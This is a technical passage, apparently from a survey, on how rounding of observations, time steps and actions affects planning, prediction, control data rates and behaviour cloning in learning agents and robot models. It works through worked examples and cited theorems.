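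If the hidden state has finitely many possible values, one suitable grid contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/n$. With eight temperature cells and $n = 10$, the grid contains 19,448 beliefs, and rounding changes no probability by more than 0.0875. With 40 cells of 1 °C each and the same $n$, it contains about 8.2 billion beliefs. For a continuous state, Saldi and colleagues first round the states and then the probabilities.

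The theorem requires three kinds of continuity:

- The cost must be bounded, and it must change continuously with the state and action.
- The transition probabilities must be weakly continuous, which means that a slight change in the temperature or the action has only a slight effect on the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next temperature.
- The observation channel must be continuous in total variation, so that a slight change in the temperature changes the probability of every set of readings only slightly.

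The set of actions must also be compact, like the range of valve positions from 0 to 1 with both ends included, and the state must not tend to diverge to infinity too quickly.

The heater's sensor fails the third condition. The reading is 100 just below 25 °C and 101 at 25 °C, so an arbitrarily small change in temperature can change the probability of a reading from 0 to 1. Adding noise before rounding makes the probabilities change smoothly. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the probability of a reading above the edge is 50% at 25 °C and 58% at 25.1 °C. Saldi and colleagues include this case in their examples, as a channel with countably many readings whose probabilities each vary continuously with the state. Without the third condition, small changes in a belief may have large effects on the next belief, and the proof no longer applies. The policies may still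 be good, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem takes the sensor as given. It doesn't show that the sensor is fine enough, because the optimal policy being approximated uses only that sensor's readings. It also doesn't give a rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to choose a grid. Saldi and colleagues explain that rates usually require stronger conditions on how fast costs and transition probabilities can change. They add that beliefs generally violate these conditions.

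Suppose that, for a single decision, each action's reward changes by at most $L$ per degree. The temperature is at most $\Delta/2$ from the midpoint of its bin, so an agent that picks the best action for the midpoint loses at most $L\Delta$ from the sensor's rounding. If $L = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.5 with 5 °C bins and at most 0.05 with half-degree bins.

If the best action can change abruptly, the width of the bins alone doesn't limit how much reward is lost to rounding. Suppose the room is at 20.99 °C or 21.01 °C with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for heating below 21 °C or leaving the room alone above it, and 0 otherwise. With the exact temperature it always earns 1. A sensor that rounds to the nearest tenth reports 21.0 °C both times, so an error of 0.01 °C reduces the average reward to 0.5. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would distinguish these two temperatures, but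 not 20.999 and 21.001 °C. For any one distribution of temperatures, repeatedly splitting the bins brings the reward of a single decision close to the optimum, provided the agent knows the probabilities within each bin.

A planner that replaces each bin with its midpoint can fail however narrow the bins are. Water that contains melting ice stays at 0 °C. Suppose heating a tank gives a reward of 1 while any ice is left and 0 afterwards, and doing nothing always gives 0.5. The midpoint of the bin from 0 to $\Delta$ is above freezing, so heating gives no reward in the finite model's version of that bin, and the planner does nothing. It gets 0.5 per step instead of 1, however small $\Delta$ is. A planner whose model weighted the temperatures in each bin by how often they occur would choose to heat once the bins were small enough. In the theorem of Saldi and colleagues, the designer can choose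 the weights within each bin almost freely, because continuity makes them irrelevant in the limit.

### Predicting real numbers without choosing a bin width

A predictor has its own reasons to avoid a fixed bin width. Wide bins hide patterns, and narrow ones each contain too few readings to learn from. Ryabko, in *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification*, mixes over all widths, much as CTW mixes over all trees. He starts with a sequence of partitions in which each splits the bins of the one before. At each level $i$, a universal predictor for finite alphabets gives the observed string of bins a probability $P_i$. Dividing this by the product of the bins' widths turns it into a density, which makes the levels comparable. The mixture is

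$$r(x_{1:t}) = \sum_i \omega_i\, \frac{P_i(x^{[i]}_1 \dots x^{[i]}_t)}{\lambda(x^{[i]}_1)\cdots\lambda(x^{[i]}_t)},$$

where $x^{[i]}$ is the bin that contains $x$ at level $i$, $\lambda$ is its width, and the positive weights $\omega_i$ sum to 1.

For example, suppose the readings lie between 0 and 1 and the first three are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Each level predicts the next bin with the KT estimator, extended from two symbols to several.

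| Number of bins | Bins of the three readings | Probability | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3125 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0781 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.0031 | 1.6 |

Four bins do best so far. Two bins are too coarse to show how close together the readings are, and eight bins split them up. If all four levels of binning start with equal weight, the four-bin level now has about half the total weight.

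Finer levels gain weight as data accumulate. With $k$ bins and $t$ independent readings, learning the bins' probabilities adds $\tfrac{k-1}{2}\log_2 t$ bits to the code length, to leading order. For a million readings, this is about 70 bits with 8 bins and about 10,200 bits with 1,024 bins, and even the larger figure is only about 0.01 bits per reading. By dominance, the mixture uses at most $\log_2(1/\omega_i)$ bits more than level $i$ does.

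Ryabko's guarantee applies to processes that are stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long sequence shows all of those statistics. If such a process has density $p$ and a finite entropy rate, which is its average value of $-\log_2 p$ per reading in the long run, then with probability 1

$$\frac1t \log_2 \frac{p(x_{1:t})}{r(x_{1:t})} \to 0$$

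The average excess log-loss per reading tends to zero. This is much weaker than Solomonoff's bound, because the total excess can still grow without limit. Ryabko showed that no predictor can do much better on stationary and ergodic sources, even with finite alphabets, because for any predictor there is such a source on which its error exceeds a fixed amount infinitely often.

Dębowski rediscovered the construction and at first presented it as his own. In *Corrections to "Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure"* (2023), he credits Ryabko but says that Ryabko's published proof from 2009 covers only Markov processes. Ryabko himself states the theorem for all stationary and ergodic processes with a finite entropy rate. The crucial step in his proof is that the entropy rates of the rounded data approach that of the exact data. Ryabko says this follows easily, and Dębowski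 proves it in full.

His proof requires a finite reference measure, which replaces width in the formula. Ordinary length is finite for a sensor that covers 0 to 40 °C, but not for the whole real line. There, a predictor can use the probabilities of a bell curve instead, though the proof then requires a finite entropy rate relative to that curve. Some condition is necessary because no universal code exists even for the whole numbers.

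Suzuki (2014), in *Universal Bayesian Measures and Universal Histogram Sequences*, extends the mixture to discrete data, continuous data and combinations of the two. His claim that it then works unconditionally for every stationary and ergodic source is too strong. His proof requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and its binned version to tend to zero, and he infers this from convergence at each point. But when he bins the real line by length, the outermost bins are infinitely wide, so the binned density there is zero. For a bell curve, the divergence is therefore infinite at every level of binning.

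These results are also less useful to an agent than to a forecaster, because an agent changes its behaviour as it learns, so its percepts aren't stationary. Computation is another obstacle. Dębowski estimates that one predictor based on this mixture could take time proportional to the fifth power of the number of readings.

### Temperatures exactly on a bin edge

Rounding also affects whether a world is computable. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any given precision. Another program could then find the number's bin by computing closer approximations until the margin of error lies entirely on one side of the nearest edge. This works for every temperature except one exactly on an edge. If 25 °C is an edge and the room is at exactly 25 °C, every approximation leaves open the possibility that the temperature is slightly lower, so the program never stops.

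No program can correctly round every computable number, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For any program $p$, define a temperature that is $25 - 2^{-k}$ °C if $p$ stops at step $k$, and exactly 25 °C if $p$ never stops. This temperature is computable, because running $p$ for $k$ steps determines it to within $2^{-k}$. Its reading is 100 if $p$ stops and 101 if $p$ runs forever, so a program that rounded it correctly would determine whether $p$ stops.

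A sequence of computable temperatures can thus produce an incomputable string of readings, in which each reading encodes whether a particular program stops. Realizability then fails, even though the underlying physics is computable. But the first $n$ readings can be computed from $n$ and the number of the first $n$ programs that stop, by running all $n$ programs until that many have stopped. These two numbers take roughly $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the universal predictor's total log-loss on this string grows only logarithmically with $n$.

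In practice, a sensor can work from an approximation accurate to within 0.01 °C and report the bin that contains it. The reading is correct unless the temperature is within 0.01 °C of an edge, where the sensor may report either neighbouring bin. If the temperature has a smooth distribution, it almost never lies exactly on an edge, so the program that keeps refining the approximation stops with probability 1. For a temperature spread evenly over the heater's range, the chance that the program needs a precision finer than $2^{-20}$ °C is less than one in a million. Adding Gaussian noise before rounding also removes the problem for a predictor, because the probability of each reading is then a computable function of the temperature, even at 25 °C.

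## How many bits and time steps control requires

An unheated room settles at the outdoor temperature whatever its starting temperature, so an agent's error about the temperature shrinks even without new readings. But a broom balanced on a hand falls faster the further it leans, so a small error about its angle soon becomes a large one. The data-rate theorem gives the exact number of bits per step that an agent needs to control processes like the broom.

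### Stretching and dividing an interval

In the simplest case, a single number $x$ measures the distance from a target, and each step changes it to

$$x' = ax + u,$$

where $a$ is a known constant and $u$ is the agent's action, which can be any real number. The agent doesn't see $x$, only a reading of $R$ bits.

Suppose the agent knows that $x$ lies in an interval of width $w$. The reading divides this interval into at most $2^R$ parts, so at best the agent is left with a part of width $w/2^R$. The process then stretches that part by a factor of $|a|$. The action moves the interval without changing its width, because the agent knows what it did. The new width is

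$$w' = \frac{|a|}{2^R}\,w,$$

which is smaller than $w$ exactly when $R > \log_2 |a|$. For $a = 3$ the limit is about 1.58 bits. With one bit per step, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.5 each time and is 58 times as wide after ten steps. With two bits it shrinks by a factor of 0.75, and after ten steps 6% of it remains. If $|a|$ is less than 1, as in the unheated room, the agent needs no bits at all.

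No code can beat this limit. In $n$ steps the agent can receive at most $2^{Rn}$ different strings of readings. Two starting values that produce the same string lead to the same actions, so the process stretches the distance between them by $|a|^n$. If the agent keeps $x$ inside an interval of width $c$ in both cases, the two starting values must be within $c/|a|^n$ of each other. The starting values from which the agent can succeed therefore have total width at most $c\,(2^R/|a|)^n$. If $2^R < |a|$, this width tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the agent must fail for some starting values. The argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, so it applies to AIXI too.

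Noise adds to the uncertainty at every step. If the noise can fall anywhere in a range of width $d$, then

$$w' = \frac{|a|}{2^R}\,w + d, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad w = \frac{d}{1 - |a|/2^R}.$$

For $a = 3$ and two bits, the width settles at $4d$. Each reading narrows it from $4d$ to $d$, the process stretches it to $3d$, and the noise adds $d$. A third bit would reduce the final width to $1.6d$. With exactly $\log_2|a|$ bits, for example one bit when $a = 2$, the width grows by $d$ at every step, so the agent needs more than $\log_2|a|$ bits when there is noise.

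Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, give the same bound for every pair of sensor and controller, and note that $R$ has to exceed the limit only on average. With $a = 3$, an agent could receive one bit, then two, then two again, which averages 1.67 bits per step. Without noise, the width then shrinks to 27/32 of its size every three steps.

### Several directions at once

A process with several dimensions stretches its state by different factors in different directions, or modes. If $\lambda_i$ is the factor for mode $i$, control requires

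$$R > \sum_{i\,:\,|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

For factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the limit is $1.58 + 0.58 = 2.17$ bits. The third mode shrinks on its own, so it needs no bits. The derivation is the same as before, with volume instead of width. In the two unstable directions, each step multiplies the volume of the uncertain region by 4.5, so the reading has to divide it by more than 4.5.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter with a general version of this theorem for linear systems, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans with a version for random noise and mean squared error. The limit on the number of bits is exact in any number of dimensions, but Gupta and Murray's bound on how closely the agent can hold the state is exact only in one dimension, because a region with a small volume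 can still be very long.

### Fixed bins and bins that rescale

The $4d$ in the example requires only a sensor with four fixed bins of width $d$, covering $-2d$ to $2d$. The agent cancels the midpoint of whichever bin it reads. But if $x$ starts at $5d$, the agent reads the outermost bin, whose midpoint is $1.5d$, and corrects by $4.5d$. The next value is about $15d - 4.5d = 10.5d$, and $x$ keeps growing.

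Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, also found that even without noise, no strategy based on readings from fixed bins brings an unstable linear process to zero from every starting point. Suppose $a = 3$ and three bins of width 1 cover the range from −1.5 to 1.5. Starting at 0.1 and cancelling the current bin's midpoint at each step gives 0.3, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.9, repeated endlessly. Starting at 0.11 gives 0.33, 0.99, −0.03, −0.09 and then a quite different path. Two starting values a millionth apart end up a whole bin apart after about 13 steps.

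This behaviour is chaotic, and Delchamps reports that it differs substantially from what engineers would predict if they treated the rounding error as noise. In the example, independent noise would make successive values of $x$ uncorrelated, but for a typical starting value their correlation is 1/3.

*Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems* (Brockett and Liberzon, 2000) solved the problem by changing the width of the bins over time. If $x$ is out of range, the sensor first zooms out, widening its range, which has to grow faster than $x$. Suppose $a = 3$, $x = 100$, the range is ±2 and the agent takes no action. If the range becomes ten times as wide at each step, it contains $x$ on the fourth step, when $x$ is 8,100 and the range is ±20,000. The sensor then zooms in, narrowing the range. With four bins and no noise, the range shrinks to 1% of its width in about 16 steps and keeps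 shrinking, so $x$ tends to zero. The agent can calculate the current bin width from past readings, so the sensor doesn't have to use any bits to send it. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with quantized state measurements* (Liberzon and Nešić, 2007) extended the method to unknown disturbances by switching repeatedly between zooming out and zooming in.

Rescaling requires memory. The same two-bit reading may stand for 15 at one time and 0.015 at another, so the latest reading is meaningless without the scale, which depends on every rescaling since the start. Gupta and Murray add that a sensor and controller with finite memory can never bring a noise-free unstable process all the way to zero.

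Unbounded random noise, such as Gaussian noise, also rules out fixed bins. A large disturbance eventually throws $x$ far out of range, and Nair and Evans showed that no number of fixed bins keeps the mean squared distance bounded. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that with rescaling, for $a$ of at least 1, the smallest sufficient number of symbols is $\lfloor a \rfloor + 1$, where $\lfloor a \rfloor$ is $a$ rounded down. That makes four symbols for $a = 3$, three for $a = 2.5$ and two for any $a$ below 2.

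Their method for two symbols uses one bit for two purposes. In most steps the bit gives the sign of $x$, and the agent pushes $x$ towards zero. For $a = 1.5$ and noise between −1 and 1, this alone holds $x$ between −4 and 4. To handle larger disturbances, the bit instead shows, at scheduled steps known to both sides, whether $x$ is still within the range the agent assumes. If it isn't, the agent stops acting and enlarges the assumed range at each step until a bit shows that $x$ is inside. Earlier methods reserved a symbol for "out of range", which is why the best previous result, by Serdar Yüksel, needed one more symbol. The mean squared distance of $x$ from zero stays bounded if the noise's size, raised to some power above 2, has a finite average, which is a slightly stronger condition than finite variance.

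### Wrong readings, unknown processes and other goals

These derivations assume that every bit arrives correctly. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers channels that can corrupt any message. Large deviations then become much more common, with probabilities that fall off at best like a power of their size. To see why, suppose $a = 3$ and the chance that the agent still hasn't corrected an error after $k$ steps is $0.2^k$. By then $x$ has grown by a factor of about $3^k$. The contributions to the average distance shrink like $0.6^k$, so the average is finite, but the contributions to the mean squared distance grow like $1.8^k$, so the mean square is infinite.

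The agent may also not know $a$ exactly. Suppose $a$ can take any value between 2.6 and 3.4 at each step, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. With four equal bins, a value in the bin from 0.5 to 1 can end up anywhere between 1.3 and 3.4, a range of 2.1, which is wider than the original 2. Two bits would be enough if $a$ were known to be 3. Moving the inner edges from ±0.5 to ±0.57 narrows the outer bins and reduces the worst case to 1.94, so the uncertainty shrinks again. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits on the bits needed for such problems and, in one dimension, a quantiser that needs the fewest possible. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough even when $a$ is random and has no upper limit.

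These results hold when $a$ is uncertain, and they don't require the agent to learn it more precisely. An agent that starts without a model would have to learn the process from the same few bits it needs for control, and the theorems don't establish how many bits that would take. For nonlinear processes, the question also depends on the goal of control. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear processes, whereas similar methods solve all of them for linear ones.

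Stability is also a different goal from reward, because an agent can keep $x$ bounded and still earn no reward if the target is narrower than the bound. *A Characterization of the Minimal Average Data Rate* (Silva, Derpich and colleagues, 2014) derives a lower bound on the rate needed for a given level of performance. The result applies to noisy linear processes with one input and one output, under Gaussian assumptions, and the paper's coding scheme comes within 1.254 bits of the lower bound. Gupta and Murray say the best-performing codes are largely unknown.

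However, an agent that discounts the future may earn a high return even when its bit rate is below the stability limit. Suppose $a = 3$, there is no noise, the agent gets one bit per step, and it earns 1 whenever $x$ is within 0.5 of the target. If it initially knows $x$ to within an interval of width 0.001, the width stays below 1 for the first 17 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent is guaranteed a return of at least 0.85, even though it will eventually lose control.

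### Time as a second rounding

The step length is a design choice too, and it determines $a$. Suppose a process follows $dx/dt = x + u$, with time in seconds. Over a step of $\delta$ seconds an error grows by a factor of $e^\delta$, so the agent needs more than

$$\log_2 e^{\delta} \approx 1.44\,\delta$$

bits per step, or 1.44 bits per second for any step length. A step of 1.1 seconds gives $a = 3$ and the familiar 1.58 bits. With ten steps per second the limit is 0.144 bits per step, and a one-bit reading is more than enough.

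The action stays fixed between readings while the process keeps changing. If the agent could set $u = -2x$ continuously, $x$ would decay smoothly to zero. If it holds each action for $\delta$ seconds, every step multiplies $x$ by $2 - e^{\delta}$. For a tenth of a second this factor is 0.895, close to the 0.905 of continuous control. Beyond 1.1 seconds it falls below −1, so $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude, even though each reading is exact. This happens because the rule was designed for continuous control. At 1.1 seconds, the weaker rule $u = -1.5x$ would bring $x$ to zero by the next reading.

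For a broad class of smooth processes, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, bound the gap at time $t$ between the path under continuous control and the path under held actions:

$$\text{gap} \le \delta\,\frac{C}{K}\,e^{Kt}$$

Here $K$ limits how sharply the direction of motion changes with the state, and $C$ is another constant that depends on the process and policy. At any fixed time, the gap goes to zero as the steps get shorter, but the bound grows exponentially with time.

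Some common learning methods perform worse with shorter time steps, even though shorter steps should only help. An agent that acts a thousand times a second can always imitate one that acts ten times a second by repeating each action a hundred times.

### Why short steps hide the value of an action

Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimated value $Q(s,a)$ in the current state $s$, but an action that lasts a millisecond hardly affects the return. Suppose a wrong action loses one unit of reward per second while the agent holds it, and the best achievable return is 10. If we ignore discounting within the step, the values are as follows.

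| Step length | Best action | Wrong action | Difference | Difference per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 s | 10 | 9.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

A network whose estimates are off by up to 0.02 ranks the actions correctly with time steps of a tenth of a second, but with steps of a millisecond it ranks them mostly by chance. A planner that averages sampled futures has a similar problem. If the randomness in the returns stays the same, detecting a difference 100 times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many samples. Only an agent that computes values exactly avoids these problems.

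Tallec and colleagues prove this in general from the Bellman equation. With a reward rate $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ per second,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta + \gamma^{\delta}\,V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the value of the policy that the agent follows afterwards. In a short step the state moves only a distance proportional to $\delta$. If $V$ is smooth, every term on the right then differs from its limit by an amount of order $\delta$, so $Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(\delta)$ for every action. In continuous time $Q$ equals $V$ and contains no information about which action is better. Adjusting the discount to the step length, as in the bit-by-bit code for actions, keeps the agent from becoming short-sighted but doesn't prevent this collapse.

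The remedy goes back to Leemon Baird, who described the problem in 1994. The agent learns the last column of the table, called the rescaled advantage:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\delta}$$

This quantity has a limit that still depends on the action. In Deep Advantage Updating (DAU), the version by Tallec and colleagues, one network learns $V$, another learns $A$, and the agent ranks actions by $A$ alone. The size of each learning update must also shrink in proportion to $\delta$. If it shrinks faster, learning stops in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, the networks' parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

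Exploration needs a similar correction. An agent that acts at random in some fraction of its steps explores less as the steps get shorter, because the random actions cancel out. Suppose it pushes an object left or right at random at each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the typical change in speed after one second is 32% of what a steady push would produce. With steps of a millisecond, it is 3%. DAU uses random disturbances that persist across many steps, so the agent keeps pushing in one direction long enough to reach new states.

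Tallec and colleagues compared DAU with two standard forms of Q-learning, DDPG for continuous actions and DQN for a finite set of actions, on simulated control tasks at various step lengths. They used the corrected discount for all three methods and averaged five runs per setting. DAU performed reasonably at every step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on the four-legged robot and on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, random variation hid any difference.

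On Half-Cheetah, DAU's results also varied with the step length. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the runner can get stuck in poor gaits, such as sliding on its back, which would make the value jump between neighbouring states and violate the theorem's smoothness assumption. Their implementation also stored the same number of past steps at every step length, so with steps a tenth as long, the agent learned from experience covering a tenth as much time. Methods that learn only from their current policy's behaviour, such as PPO, may be less sensitive to the step length, but the experiments didn't include them.

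## What is lost when continuous actions are rounded

When an agent rounds an action, the motor carries out the rounded value and the error becomes part of the next state, whereas rounding an observation loses information without changing the world. Gato and many later robot models round their actions because they encode every movement as tokens from a finite vocabulary.

### How rounding errors add up

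Suppose $x$ is the distance from a target, and each step changes it to

$$x' = 1.2x + u$$

The agent sees $x$ exactly, but its action $u$ has to be a multiple of 0.02, so each action is off by up to 0.01. If the agent carries out a ten-step plan without looking at $x$ again, the process enlarges the first error nine times, the next one eight times, and so on. In the worst case, the drift after ten steps is

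$$0.01\,(1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + \dots + 1.2^9) \approx 0.26,$$

and after thirty steps it is nearly 12.

If the agent instead looks at $x$ before every step and aims for $u = -0.7x$, each step halves the deviation and then adds a new rounding error. The drift stays below $0.01\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 0.02$, however long the agent runs. In general, if each step multiplies a deviation by a factor $c$ below 1, rounding errors of up to $\varepsilon$ per step add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-c)$. If $c$ is above 1, the errors grow exponentially.

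An agent that learns from recordings must also learn to correct deviations from the target, but an expert who rarely deviates demonstrates few corrections.

### Behaviour cloning with rounded actions

To clone an expert with a token model, a training program rounds each recorded action to a token, and a network learns to predict the tokens by minimising log-loss. When the network controls the robot, the robot executes the representative value of each predicted token. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses the mismatch between the recorded and executed actions. Suppose the expert opened a valve to 0.53, and the nearest token stands for 0.55. The recording shows what happened after the valve was opened to 0.53, but the robot will open it to 0.55. Even if the network predicts every token correctly on the recordings, the robot will therefore visit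 slightly different states from the expert's, and more recordings don't change this. The mismatch would disappear if the agent could choose the exact value the expert would have chosen, but the tokens don't contain that information.

Cao and Xie prove that the damage stays limited under two main conditions. One is stability. If two runs start in the same state and meet the same noise but use different actions, the difference between their states must satisfy

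$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\,\eta^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1,$$

so that the effect of an old difference fades. The process $x' = 0.5x + u$ meets this condition with $C = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The process $x' = 1.2x + u$ fails it, even though feedback can control it, because the condition compares fixed sequences of actions. A designer can often get around this by building the feedback into the process. If a fast inner controller supplies $-0.7x$ and the agent sends only an adjustment $v$, the process that the agent deals with is $x' = 0.5x + v$.

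The other condition is smoothness, which means that a small change in the state must change the probabilities of the policy's tokens only slightly. Many policies that choose actions at random satisfy this, but a deterministic policy doesn't, because its token jumps whenever its action crosses a bin edge. For deterministic policies, Cao and Xie use a weaker condition, under which differences between actions don't count if they are below a small threshold.

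The regret is the expert's expected total reward over $H$ steps minus the agent's. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the state and action. The agent has $n$ recordings and chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the rounded expert. If the expert acts at random and the average rounding error is $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

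$$\text{regret} \lesssim H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. With 256 equal bins between −1 and 1, no action in that range is off by more than 0.0039. Leaving out the constant, the second term is 1.6 for a task of 20 steps and 39 for a task of 100 steps, whose highest possible total is 100. The bound rules out exponential growth, but for long tasks it promises little.

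Deterministic experts can do better. The first term falls in proportion to $1/n$, and the $H^2$ term disappears if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. For $x' = 0.5x + v$ and a threshold of eight times the rounding error, the action may change by at most just under a third of a unit per unit of $x$. The remaining rounding term grows only in proportion to $H\varepsilon$.

Cao and Xie show that some loss is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, which learn each step's action only from data up to that step. They construct problems in which every such method has a regret of at least order $H(1/n + \varepsilon)$ for deterministic experts and $H(1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon)$ for random ones. More recordings reduce the first term and finer bins reduce the second, but neither can make up for the other.

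For random experts, this leaves a gap between $H\varepsilon$ in the lower bound and $H^2\varepsilon$ in the upper one. Cao and Xie propose to close it with a learned model of how the state responds to each token. The agent uses the model to simulate a whole run from the true starting state, then executes the simulated actions without observing the real states. Their theorem seems to require a process without noise, although they don't state this. Suppose $x' = 0.5x + u + w$, where $w$ is new random noise at each step, and the expert chooses $u = -0.5x$, which leaves only the latest noise. The simulated run has its own noise, so its actions correct for disturbances that didn't happen in the real run. Even with a perfect model and extremely fine bins, the variance of $x$ is 5/3 of the expert's, so the regret doesn't shrink to zero as the theorem says it should.

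### A small average error can mislead

Plain bins limit the error of every action within their range. A learned quantiser, fitted to recorded actions, usually limits only the average error on those recordings, and its error can be very large for actions the expert never needed.

For example, suppose the next state is $x' = 0.5x + u$, where $u$ is the action, and every recording shows the expert holding $x$ at 1 with $u = 0.5$. If $x$ were too high by $d$, the expert would choose $u = 0.5 - 0.4d$. A learned quantiser with two codes maps actions of 0.5 or more to 0.501, and lower actions, which never occur in the recordings, to 0. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001.

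The agent starts at 1, outputs 0.501 and moves to 1.001. The expert would now choose 0.4996, which the quantiser turns into 0, so $x$ falls to about 0.5. Over the next eight steps $x$ climbs back until it slightly exceeds 1, then falls again. Bins with the same error of 0.001 would have kept $x$ within about 0.0011 of the target.

Cao and Xie prove that such failures can happen even when the process is stable, the exact expert is smooth and the recorded states are spread over a continuous range. In their deterministic example, the agent loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, however small the average rounding error $\varepsilon$ is. With Gaussian noise, the loss per step shrinks only like $1/|\log\varepsilon|$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ would cut the loss only to a third.

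They conclude that designers should prefer bins, especially for deterministic experts. But in practice, bins can have the same weakness. *TokenPB* (2026) describes how two robot models, RT-2 and OpenVLA, set their bin limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values. The guarantee doesn't cover a rare, large correction beyond those limits. The proof also covers only the harm from rounding, and a code can fail because its tokens are hard to predict.

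### Would exact actions be safer?

Leaving actions unrounded removes the rounding error, but imitation can still go wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study smooth, deterministic experts in processes that are stable with or without the expert's feedback. They prove that on some of these problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors when performing the task than on the expert's recordings, and that the ratio between the two grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding the same amount of noise to the imitator's action in every state doesn't help.

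The proof uses two processes, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The imitator can't tell from the recordings which process is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate either expert poorly. An imitator that copies the recorded behaviour closely must therefore risk destabilising one of the two processes.

Imitation has better guarantees for discrete tokens than for continuous actions. With discrete tokens, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and in some settings training with log-loss removes the dependence on length. The proofs require the imitator to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is reasonable with 50 possible tokens, but with real numbers an output of 0.5000001 counts as a complete mismatch with 0.5. Rounding makes exact matches possible again, but it adds the terms with $\varepsilon$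 to the bounds of Cao and Xie.

Cao and Xie show that in a stable process, an unrounded policy also avoids exponential growth in error if its action probabilities vary smoothly with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues find that their lower bound doesn't apply to policies with abrupt changes, policies whose randomness depends strongly on the state, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. Robot designers already use such methods. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action in several steps, and an action chunk is a short series of movements that the robot executes before it looks again. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent exponential growth. In an unstable process, by contrast, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

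In a simulation of a stable process, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning drifted furthest, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Sending no action ended with less error than any learned policy, because the process settled by itself. The researchers chose the process for its difficulty, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary robots.

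### Writing movements as tokens

Most robot models that output tokens now predict a chunk of movement at a time. A typical chunk has 32 time steps with 7 coordinates each, for the position, orientation and grip of the hand. RT-1 and RT-2 use the simplest encoding, which divides the range of each coordinate into equal bins and uses one token per coordinate at each time step. With 256 bins, each token is 8 bits, so the chunk would take 224 tokens, or 1,792 bits.

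Rounded actions reproduce movements almost perfectly, but the tokens become harder to learn from as the time steps get shorter. Suppose a coordinate's range is divided into 256 bins. If the coordinate crosses that range in 25 steps, it moves about ten bins per step. If it takes 800 steps, it moves about a third of a bin per step, so repeating the previous token is right about two-thirds of the time. A network can then reach a low log-loss without learning where the movement is going.

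*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how sampling rate affects a small Transformer trained on binned values. The model had to predict smooth curves through four given points, with the same curves sampled at 25 to 800 steps. It predicted well at low sampling rates, but its error rose steeply as the rate increased, until the model simply copied the first value. Q-learning has a similar difficulty with short time steps.

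Their own code, FAST, compresses the chunk before the network sees it:

1. It rescales each coordinate so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. A discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG images, rewrites each coordinate's path as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. FAST multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number.
4. It lists the slowest waves of all coordinates first, then the faster ones.
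5. Byte-pair encoding, a method from language models, replaces frequent combinations of these numbers with single tokens.

Only the rounding in step 3 loses information. For example, the path 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 has wave sizes of 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02 in a common scaling. Step 3 turns these into 5, −2, 0 and 0, which decode to the path 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.38. A long, smooth movement produces mostly zeros, which byte-pair encoding packs into few tokens.

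These tokens stand for different numbers of wave amplitudes, so a network can output a sequence with too many or too few amplitudes for a complete chunk. The program then has to reject or repair the sequence.

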